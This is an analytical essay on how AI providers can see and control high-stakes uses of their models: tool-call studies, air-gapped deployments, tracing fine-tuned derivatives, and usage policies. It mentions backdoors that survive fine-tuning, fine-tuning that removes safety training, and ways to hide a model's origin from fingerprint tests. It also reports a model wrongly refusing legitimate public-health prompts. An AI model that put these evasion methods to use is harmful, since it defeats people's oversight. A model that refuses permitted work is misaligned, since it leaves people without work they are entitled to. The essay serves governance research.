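A provider that mistakes a real command for a test may let a dangerous action through. Blocking the command can also cause harm, for example if a valve needs to close to stop a flood.

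The tools a developer gives a model reveal more about how it is used than most prompts do. A list that includes "close_valve", "read_pressure" and "dose_chlorine" suggests a water company even if no one names it. A provider could search for such lists without asking customers anything. This would fail if the developer offered one general tool for writing numbers to a controller, because the provider would see only a request to write 0 to address 40007.

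### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

Anthropic tried to assess tool calls at scale in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. The study defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

Claude read each call with its context, including the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. It scored risk from 1, for actions with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for actions that could cause substantial harm. It scored autonomy on a similar scale and judged whether a human was involved, whether the agent had safeguards and whether anyone could undo the action. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

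About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human seemed to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. The study also found some uses that look critical, including agents that retrieve patient records (average risk 4.4), respond to fire emergencies (3.6) and move containers of metallic sodium in laboratories (4.8).

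A provider can find such uses in its traffic, but these figures are Claude's inferences from text. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. Calling it an upper bound seems too confident, because Anthropic also says in the study that agents that look autonomous may have human review it can't observe. If an operator approves every valve command on a local screen, Claude could easily count those calls as having no human involved.

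The figure for irreversible actions is small, but it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. It also doesn't measure harm. Closing valve 7 would probably count as reversible, since someone can reopen it, but a hospital may have been without water in the meantime.

Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. It could not determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believed many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

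The study's most important limit may be that Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. In a simple loop, each request repeats the conversation so far, so Claude can often identify the steps that led to a tool call. This doesn't work if the software trims the history or divides a job among several agents. For example, one agent might read the pressure, a second choose a valve and a third close it, and the provider would see three apparently unrelated conversations.

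The sampling also favours agents that take many steps. A coding agent that edits 200 files has 200 chances to be sampled, while an agent that closes a valve only in emergencies may have two a year. Anthropic left out groups of calls that came from too few customers, as it did in its studies of conversations.

Anthropic could see much more in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it also makes the software around the model. It could follow whole sessions and measure oversight directly. New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic can't measure how often the water company's operators skip approvals or interrupt the model.

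A newer Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, also doesn't cover the agents that API customers build. Anthropic has given METR access to similar data for METR's own study.

Researchers outside the providers can study the tools instead of the traffic. Stein (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and used download counts to estimate their popularity. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the method with UK financial authorities to track payment tools, and suggests checking whether critical organisations use high-stakes tools. That would help assess their dependence on agents across several providers at once. But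 a download doesn't show that an agent called the tool, and a water company would probably keep its valve controls on a private server that the method can't find.

### Identifiers, signed logs and declared environments

Anthropic wants the industry to work on linking requests while protecting privacy. Its study cites Chan and colleagues (2024), who assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents more visible.

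An agent identifier is a name or number that an agent attaches to everything it does. If every request carried one, the provider could link the three conversations about valve 7. A vendor could also use separate identifiers to show that forty hospital groups share its single account. The vendor would have to add the identifiers and any router on the way would have to pass them on, but the provider still couldn't tell from them whether the valve moved.

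According to the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 release notes, each request to a server now carries the name of the application that sent it, but the protocol's 2026 changelog only recommends including it. The name goes to the tool's server, which may have no connection to the model's provider.

The same release removed the session number that servers could use to link calls. A server that needs to remember earlier calls can now give the model a reference to include in later ones. This might help providers by accident, because the reference passes through the model. Two calls with the same reference probably belong to the same job, even if they arrive in separate conversations.

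Signed action logs could reveal more about effects. Each entry records an action and carries a digital signature, which shows whose key signed the entry and that it hasn't been changed since. If the assistant signs the entry, the log shows only that the assistant reported sending a command. If the valve's controller signs it, the log is good evidence that the command arrived, and a sensor could confirm that the valve moved. The makers of industrial equipment would have to take part for this to work, and equipment in a pumping station can stay in service for decades.

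Majeed and colleagues found that 90.8% of applications already keep ordinary logs of at least part of what their tools do. MCP is phasing out its own logging feature, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, suggests OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for software records, as one replacement. A shared format would make logs easier to combine, but they would still be unsigned, and the provider would receive them only if customers agreed to hand them over, which they might do only after an accident. Investigators could then use the call's "id" to match the customer's log to the provider's record, if the provider's retention terms had let it keep one.

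Declared environments would take much less work. Each request would include a field where the developer says whether the call is a test, a simulation, a proposal or a live command. Providers would have to create the field and developers would have to fill it in, but customers wouldn't have to share any logs. An attacker could write "test", so a provider couldn't relax its safeguards based on the field. A legitimate water company has little reason to lie, so the field would be far more useful for finding dependence than for catching misuse. The most likely mistake is that a developer copies the test settings into the live system and forgets to change them.

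An inspector could check some of this in the customer's code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues propose scoring an agent's autonomy and oversight from the code that connects the model to its tools, without running the agent. Inspecting the code could show whether "close_valve" waits for an operator's approval, but not whether the operator reads the message before clicking "approve". The customer would have to give the inspector access to its code, so the method suits an auditor or a regulator better than a provider with thousands of customers.

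Providers could learn which of these remedies they need by comparing their guesses with customers' own answers, as with the usage studies. For example, several water companies could send calls from both a live control system and a training simulator. The provider would guess the source of each call, and its mistakes would show what it needs to ask customers to declare.

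## Models hosted by the customer or cut off from the internet

Some organisations won't send live control data to a provider's machines at all. They want the model itself on equipment they control.

Suppose the company that runs a country's electricity grid wants a model to advise its controllers on which lines to switch off during a storm. The model needs a map of the grid's weak points, which would be very useful to a saboteur, so the company doesn't want the map to leave the building. The company also needs the advice most when storms have brought down the internet lines. And if the provider is foreign, its government might order it to stop serving the grid.

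Companies also want to protect their trade secrets, and some executives fear that a provider will use what it learns to compete with them directly, as Forlini reports. "Sovereign AI" means that an organisation controls the chips, cloud and models it relies on. It was mainly a government term until it spread to companies in 2026. Speed can also be a reason to run a model locally. Samsung SDS, a customer quoted in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), runs Gemini on site to predict machine breakdowns from factory sensor data without the delay of sending the data to the cloud.

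Until recently, customers like these mostly had to use open models, as Google Cloud acknowledged in April 2025. A provider that wants to sell them a closed model has to install it in the customer's building without giving the customer a copy to run elsewhere or sell.

### From a reserved data centre to no connection at all

A dedicated cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company sets aside for one customer or one kind of customer, such as a government. The cloud company still runs it, so the model provider may see about as much as it would on an ordinary cloud platform.

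A classified cloud offers similar services on secret government networks that are separate from the public internet. The US military grades these networks by "impact level", and Impact Level 6 covers information up to "secret", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). A provider can still have people and software inside a classified cloud if the government allows it.

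Connected on-premises hardware runs the model in the customer's building but stays linked to the provider, while an air-gapped installation has no such link. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes its air-gapped version as completely disconnected from the public internet and Google Cloud.

| Arrangement | What the provider gets back | How the provider can change the model |
|---|---|---|
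| Dedicated cloud region | Depends on the contract | Through the cloud company |
| OpenAI's models in a classified cloud | What its classifiers and cleared staff find, within secrecy rules | Through the cloud, where OpenAI also updates its classifiers |
| Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users | No prompts or risk scores | By supplying a new model, which the customer tests first |
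| Gemini on connected hardware | Counts of requests, users and tokens; speed; the state of the hardware | Google manages the software over the link |
| Gemini on air-gapped hardware | Nothing automatic | Someone has to bring the new software in |

Google's connected version sends detailed data back to Google, and the customer can't turn logging off. Google Cloud lists successful requests, unique users, tokens per minute, response times, and the temperature and power use of the chips, but none of these metrics contains the text of a prompt. If the grid company used this version, Google might notice that requests jumped during storms, but it couldn't read the advice or find out whether the controllers followed it.

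### How to deliver a model without giving it away

A model's weights are the trained numbers that make it work, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model. The provider therefore encrypts them before delivery and tries to ensure that only approved software can decrypt them. A typical design uses confidential computing and remote attestation, the same techniques that could let a bank check a provider's monitoring software. It works as follows:

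1. The customer's server starts the provider's software in a confidential virtual machine, sealed off even from the customer's own administrators.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software running inside and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
3. A checking service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the service releases a decryption key to the sealed machine, which unlocks the weights and starts answering requests.

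If an administrator changes the software so that it copies the weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes too and the key never arrives.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says that the system protects both the provider's model weights and the customer's prompt data while they are in use. So the technology that lets a provider put its model in a customer's building also makes it harder for the provider to see what the model does there.

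The connected version of Gemini runs only on a server that Google has certified, with eight NVIDIA chips in a fixed configuration. The customer buys the server and gives Google the server's identification numbers, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The server must then stay connected to Google. According to Google Cloud, if it loses contact for more than 30 minutes in a row, the sealed machines shut down until the connection returns.

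This protects Google's weights, but a storm that cut the grid company's internet line for an hour would also stop the model the company had bought for use during storms. It would have to keep a second line or choose the air-gapped version.

An air-gapped machine can't contact the provider for permission. Instead, the provider can ship sealed hardware with the keys inside, or issue a digitally signed licence file that names the machine, the model and an expiry date. Someone brings in updates by hand as an encrypted package. The customer checks the provider's signature, scans the package for malware and tests the new model before using it.

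These protections can be broken. The customer has the machine in its own building and can spend as long as it likes attacking it. Researchers have more than once extracted secret keys from Intel's SGX, the technology that Google's attestation relies on. A foreign intelligence service might attempt such an attack to copy a model, though a bank would probably not risk the lawsuit.

### Who offers what

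Google made the air-gapped version of Gemini generally available on August 27, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The connected version entered public preview a week later. In April 2026, Google offered connected customers a preview of its latest Gemini Flash models on newer chips, according to Sambi. Google's current documentation lists both versions.

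Intermediaries can also supply these models. StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* describes a cloud company that offers its clients Gemini in both forms.

**OpenAI.** On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Researchers at three US nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine and use it for work that includes studying how plutonium ages.

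In February 2026, OpenAI made a separate agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. On May 1, DefenseScoop (2026) reported a group of classified-network deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. By September, users of Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, had access to newer OpenAI models.

Anthropic's Claude became available on a Palantir platform for information up to "secret" in late 2024. According to Scientific American, it was by public accounts the first large language model in classified systems. Claude Gov followed in March 2025. After a dispute over permitted uses, the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's models in March 2026. On September 10, Emil Michael, a senior official, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised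 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Mistral and Cohere, which are smaller providers based in France and Canada, also sell models for customers to run on their own premises.

### What control remains

In Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon, the government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and can't view the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov's monitoring software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything.

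Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it lacked control, but the government eventually conceded the point. Many customers would see a provider's lack of control as an advantage. The grid company, for example, doesn't want a supplier that can turn off its model in a storm. A provider that wants such customers therefore has a reason to give up the powers it would need to stop misuse.

Trained behaviour is the only technical control that always accompanies the model. A model that refuses to help plan a mass poisoning will also refuse on an air-gapped machine. But it has no outside source to check a prompt against, for example when the prompt describes a real attack as a training exercise.

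Trained refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed this with its partners once it found out. At an air-gapped site, Anthropic would learn of such refusals only if somebody reported them, and a fix that needed a new model would have to be physically brought to the site.

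Large customers can try to negotiate for models that refuse fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) cites contract documents in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". This doesn't show that the Pentagon received such a model, and OpenAI says it is not providing models without safety training.

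A contract can forbid what the model would otherwise do, but the provider has to learn of a breach before it can respond. The court describes Anthropic's usage policy for the department as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Google may have even less to enforce, because its classified contract reportedly denies it "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*).

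OpenAI claims to have kept more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and updates its own classifiers and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearance involved. OpenAI argues that this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

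I think this is better than relying on a contract alone, but OpenAI overstates what it can verify. Its classifiers may read a request to identify vehicles in an aerial photograph with no sign of whether the answer will go into a report or to a drone. OpenAI also reasons that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which its agreement rules out. But a model in the cloud could pick a target, and other software could send that target to a weapon by radio.

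Cleared staff can learn things that no classifier could detect, because they can ask an officer what a system is for. But they depend on the customer for access and may see only the projects they help with. Secrecy rules may also stop them from telling colleagues without clearance, so an OpenAI engineer could know that an entire command relies on a model while the company's head office doesn't. On Google's air-gapped systems, the people on site may work for a partner rather than Google, since Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* allows Google, a partner or both to run them.

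An expiry date gives the provider some control without a connection, because the customer has to come back for a new licence. A customer might defeat a simple check by setting the machine's clock back, though sealed hardware with its own clock makes this harder. The bigger danger is cutting off a customer that has done nothing wrong. If someone at the grid company forgot to renew a licence that ran out on a Saturday night, the controllers would lose the model. A long grace period would reduce that risk, but it would also give a customer that had broken the rules more time to keep using the model.

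Refusing to supply updates takes even longer to have an effect. Claude models don't change once deployed, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one, so a customer that stops getting new models can keep using the one it has. The customer falls behind on capability but also misses any safety improvements, so withholding updates may leave a misused system less safe than it would be with them.

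The same isolation protects customers from some of the risks of depending on a provider. An outage at Google wouldn't stop an air-gapped copy of Gemini, and an unannounced model change couldn't reach it. But a fault present at delivery could remain for years, and the provider would have to contact each site to get it fixed.

### What the paperwork reveals

A provider may know much more about the purpose of one of these installations than about an ordinary API account. If the grid company ordered an air-gapped system, the provider would probably learn the system's site, size and purpose during the sale. Anyone can read that Venado's uses include plutonium research, even though the prompts are on a classified network.

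Military contracts tend to be less specific. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts, signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million each, covered prototypes for the whole of the armed forces, with uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". So the companies knew that their models might do critical work, but they couldn't tell from these broad purposes alone which units would come to rely on the models.

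According to the court, defence contractors also supply the government with products that contain Claude or that they built with its help. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon needn't mention any of these products.

The customer may not have a full list of what depends on the model either. When the US Department of Health and Human Services was preparing to disable Claude in March 2026, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Michael has since said the Pentagon made a mistake by relying on a single model. Vincent quotes him worrying about what would have happened if that model had fallen behind its competitors.

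The Pentagon's removal of Claude offers a rare chance to measure how much a provider can learn from its contracts, because the department had to find the models before it could remove them from all its systems. An auditor with security clearance could compare the systems the department found with those that Anthropic could have named in February from its contracts, partners and cleared staff. The auditor should look most closely at critical systems that Anthropic couldn't have named, because Anthropic couldn't have warned the people who relied on them about a fault.

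## Tracing fine-tuned models back to their base

Unlike a provider that installs a closed model on a customer's premises, a developer that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who has the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can change the model, rename it and publish the result. To find these users, the developer may first have to recognise that their models are derived from its own.

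### What a derivative inherits

A derivative is a model made from an existing one, called its base. The most common method is fine-tuning, which continues training the base on new examples. Merging combines the weights of several models, often as a weighted average. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, either by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation) or by removing parts of the network (pruning). Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs and does not require copying any weights.

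Fine-tuning takes less compute than training a new model because it keeps most of what the base model has learned, including its mistakes. Suppose the triage vendor from the earlier example downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on emergency notes and names the result WardSort. If the base model sometimes reads "mcg" (micrograms) as milligrams, and few of the vendor's notes mention doses, WardSort will probably make the same mistake. A hospital that hears about the fault in the base model has no reason to connect it with WardSort.

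Some inherited flaws are planted deliberately. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, in Qwen and Llama models, and the vulnerabilities remained after fine-tuning.

A fine-tuned model may keep its base's faults but lose its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

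A model's ancestry can also be long. Hong and colleagues traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some nine steps away from the finished model. These dependencies include looser links than fine-tuning, such as using one model to write or filter another's training data.

### Hosted fine-tuning and downloaded weights

If the vendor fine-tunes a model on the provider's service, the provider runs the training and hosts the result. The provider can record the base model, the account and the date, so it can look up every derivative of a faulty model. The training examples, if the provider keeps them, would also be strong evidence that the vendor's software sorts emergency patients.

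The base model's developer has no such record when a vendor fine-tunes downloaded weights. The vendor can train WardSort on its own machines without telling anyone. If it rents a training service from a cloud company instead, that company has the record, but the developer may never see it.

### Records, planted marks and weights

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts fingerprinting methods by the access they need. Some need only the model's answers to queries, some need its internal activity while it runs, and others need its weights. The table also includes methods that depend on the developer's own records or preparation.

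| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared lineage | The derivative's model card | The card may omit the base or name the wrong one |
| Planted fingerprint or watermark | A mark that the developer added before release | Further training may remove it |
| Comparing weights | The weights of both models | It can't detect distillation, or test a model behind an API |
| Comparing answers | Answers from the suspect, the base and some unrelated models | Separately trained models can behave alike |
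| Training-order test | Part of the base's training data, in order | It takes many queries, and outsiders rarely have the order |

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. A model card is the description that accompanies a published model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that the card's field for naming a base model is optional and unverified. They cite a count in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent, though an uploader may have left the field empty only out of haste.

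A developer can plant a fingerprint by training the model to answer a secret phrase with an odd reply, and later try the phrase on suspected copies. According to *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025), such fingerprints usually require changes to the model, may make it perform worse, and can disappear in fine-tuning. They also can't help trace models that the developer has already released without them.

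Comparing weights is much more reliable. Each layer of a network has thousands of internal units, and their order is arbitrary when training starts, so unit 500 in one model would resemble unit 500 in a separately trained model only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches fall in the same positions.

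They tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 that were related. One derivative had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its base. *SELF* (2025), which uses a different weight fingerprint, found that Llama 2 stayed recognisable even after fine-tuning had badly damaged its performance.

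Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple version of Zhu and colleagues' test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. A second version realigns the units first. It also separated related from unrelated models, but it doesn't give exact error probabilities.

Weight comparison now needs so little data and time that it can be used routinely. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full weights take up about 15 gigabytes, and it runs in around two minutes. In a fairly small test of 15 published models against eight possible bases, it identified all 13 true pairs and raised no false alarms on the other 107 pairs.

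The tool can also work out the proportions in which models were merged. For example, if a merged model is 70% model A and 30% model B, a weight that is 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B becomes 0.13 in the merged model. One weight isn't enough to determine the proportions, but the tool can solve for them using about half a million sampled weights. In one case, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published values.

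None of these methods can trace a distilled model back to the model it was trained to imitate. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random weights, even though it may have learned that model's mistakes.

### Testing a model through its answers

If WardSort is available only through an API, a tester has to compare its answers with those of possible base models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give several models the same short, unpredictable prompts and check whether they produce the same next token. They avoid prompts like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue with "be".

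Suppose an unrelated model has a 30% chance of agreeing with the base on each of 100 prompts, independently of the others. It would agree on 30 prompts on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. If the suspect agrees on 45, it is 15 above that average, or about 3.3 standard deviations. An unrelated model would agree on 45 or more about once in 920 tries.

That is good evidence against a single suspect model, but not if the tester found the model by screening a thousand. If all thousand were unrelated to the base, about one would reach 45 by luck, and the chance of at least one false match would be roughly two in three. To keep that chance below 5%, the tester would have to require at least 50 agreements, and would then miss a real derivative that scored 45.

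Nikolić and colleagues use this kind of correction when they compare a suspect model with many others. On more than 600 small models, 90–95% of their matches were correct, and they found 80–90% of the derivatives.

The correction accounts for chance agreement, but two models can also be alike for reasons other than descent. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the agreement test on two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data. The two agreed on 80% of prompts, whereas one of them agreed with a fine-tuned version of itself on only 77%. In such cases, more prompts would make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues saw precision fall for this reason as they added prompts.

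*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses more carefully chosen multiple-choice questions, ones on which the base model firmly and consistently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks. Two good models that are unrelated may both name the capital of France correctly, but they are less likely to make the same odd mistake. In one example, a model derived from the base gave the base's answer to 39 of 40 such questions, while an unrelated model from the same company did so for 10.

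With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would match, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs, which included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled models. Nikolić and colleagues' test detected 19.4% on the same benchmark. Much of the difference came from prompt format, since many derivatives were built for chat prompts and some bases for plain text. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected about 82% and Stemma about 90%. A published error rate may therefore be a poor guide to how a test performs on a product with its own hidden instructions.

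Even a 1% false positive rate means about ten false matches among a thousand unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on their scores alone.

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of similar training data by testing for the order of the data. Models memorize examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. If the developer shuffled the data, an independently trained model should not show the same pattern. For all but six of more than 40 derivatives of open models, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error in a Pythia model, which seems to have been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one named in its documentation.

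The base model's developer can run this test privately. An outside auditor would need the developer to disclose at least part of the order, and developers may refuse because of copyright claims or competition.

### Composer 2 and Pangu

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the launch materials presented it as a new Cursor model and didn't name a base. Reports soon followed that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

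Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. It said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. It also said that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". eWeek quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger as saying, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base."

Cursor then documented the lineage properly in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes training Kimi K2.5 further, mostly on code, and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Rush also names the base model and thanks the team behind it in Cursor's announcement of the report, *A technical report on Composer 2*.

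The partnership was authorised but disclosed late, so at launch Cursor's customers couldn't have connected a fault in Kimi K2.5 with the tool they were using. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch, so a later Composer may have nothing to do with Kimi. A useful lineage record therefore has to name the exact version, because the product's name may not be enough to identify the base model.

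Other cases remain disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between statistical patterns in their weights. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. That comparison makes the figure look suspicious, but no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

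### Licences for open weights

A developer can attach conditions to its weights even if it can't track where the weights go. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found an explicit licence for 85% of them but an acceptable use policy for only 21.2%.

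About 61% had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people use a model for almost anything. A separate policy that forbids some uses then conflicts with the licence. Alibaba has published such a policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. US courts have often been reluctant to enforce terms that users had no clear notice of, and copyright may not cover model weights at all.

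Some developers, including Meta, write the policy into a custom licence, which gives it a stronger legal basis. But the developer still has to find violations, and Chae and colleagues note that it often has no practical way to do so.

Providers may learn more about legitimate use from attribution clauses than from bans. A commenter in the online discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quotes the model's licence, which requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently. (Cursor's partnership may have had its own terms.) The thresholds measure commercial size, so a firm that supplies forty hospital groups could easily fall below them.

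### From the base to the hospital

A successful trace would show that WardSort comes from a particular base, but not that forty hospital groups use it. The tester must also already suspect WardSort and be able to query it or read its weights. If the vendor never published the model and it runs only on hospital servers, an outsider can do neither.

Kuditipudi and colleagues have a version of their test that needs only text. Given at least several hundred thousand tokens, it might let a developer estimate how much of the text on a social media site comes from its model. This is about as close as these methods get to detecting use without knowing where to look, but it wouldn't detect a model's use in triage software, whose rankings aren't posted online.

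Even if the developer found the hospitals, it couldn't repair their software. Tse and colleagues stress that nobody can close an open-weight model after its release, and that updates work only if people downstream choose to adopt them. The developer could publish a corrected base model and a warning about micrograms, but the old weights would remain on other people's disks. The vendor would then have to notice the warning, repeat its fine-tuning, test the result and deliver it to every hospital.

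Most tests based on a model's answers are designed on the assumption that nobody is trying to evade them, so they suit honest vendors better than people who sell models without safeguards. But an honest vendor could just name its base model, and a compulsory field on the model card would take less work than any statistical test. Comparing weights could then show whether vendors had filled in the field correctly.

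To find out how much checking is necessary, a health regulator could send inspectors to a hundred hospitals that run open-weight models, scan the weights on their servers and compare the results with the vendors' paperwork. If the paperwork nearly always listed the right base model, the regulator would mainly need a list of which hospitals run which products to know whom to warn about a faulty base. If the paperwork was often wrong or blank, that list wouldn't be enough, and the scans would be worth repeating.

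## Usage policies for high-stakes uses

Unlike a health regulator, which can send inspectors into a hospital, a model provider usually has only its usage policy to control high-stakes uses. Customers accept this policy as part of the contract. These policies either ban a high-stakes use outright or allow it on conditions, most often that a person checks the model's output.

### Bans and conditions

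Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans work on weapons, including targeting software, and any use that helps disrupt critical infrastructure such as power grids. It also bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice. Customers may use Claude for recommendations about individuals in medicine, law, credit, insurance and employment, but a qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI was involved. The policy's list of high-risk uses includes "setting triage or waitlist priority", which the triage software in the earlier example does.

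Anthropic sets separate conditions for machinery. If the water company let Claude close valves without an operator's approval, a qualified person would have to be able to watch and stop the equipment, and a separate controller would have to enforce limits such as maximum pressure. The equipment would also have to stop or hold a safe state if it lost its connection to Anthropic. Usage policies rarely address dependence on a model, but this last condition does, because it makes the customer plan for the model being unavailable. Anthropic doesn't require a hospital that uses Claude for triage to make such a plan.

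OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban the development, purchase and use of weapons. They also ban automating high-stakes actions without human review in twelve areas, including medicine, credit and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) applied this rule only to "decisions". The new wording adds transactions, submissions and other steps, so it also covers agents' actions that may not count as decisions, such as submitting an insurance claim. Anyone who builds a tool that gives tailored legal or medical advice must involve a licensed professional. In *Using Operator in line with our policies*, OpenAI also tells users of its own agent not to automate share trading.

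The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy covers most high-stakes uses in one clause, which forbids automated decisions made without human supervision that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare, finance, law and insurance. Meta's policy for Llama 4 is stricter in places and forbids using the model to operate critical infrastructure. A water company that used Llama 4 this way would break Meta's rules by doing something Anthropic allows, but Meta is much less likely to find out because Llama 4 is an open-weight model.

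| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Ban on disruption; conditions for running equipment | Human review | No separate rule | Ban on operating it |
| Medicine and law | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Human review; a licensed professional for tailored advice | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions | Ban on unlicensed practice |
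| Credit, insurance and employment | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Human review | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions | Ban on discrimination in credit and employment |
| Weapons | Ban | Ban | Ban on illegal goods and on aiding violent extremism | Ban on weapons development and military use |
| Business-to-business exemption | None now | None | None | None |

Governments can get exceptions to usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiate them with individual customers, and in November 2024 Meta allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

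Anthropic used to exempt business customers too. It said in its August 2025 *Usage Policy Update* that its high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. A vendor selling triage software to hospitals could have thought it was exempt. The current policy, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to November 12, 2026, applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation.

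The high-stakes requirements still exclude internal summaries and analysis that aren't the final recommendation, and a customer can skip human review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim. The triage vendor might argue that its ranking is only analysis for a nurse to use. That would be reasonable if the nurse decides who goes first, but not if the software reorders the queue by itself.

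### From sign-up to appeal

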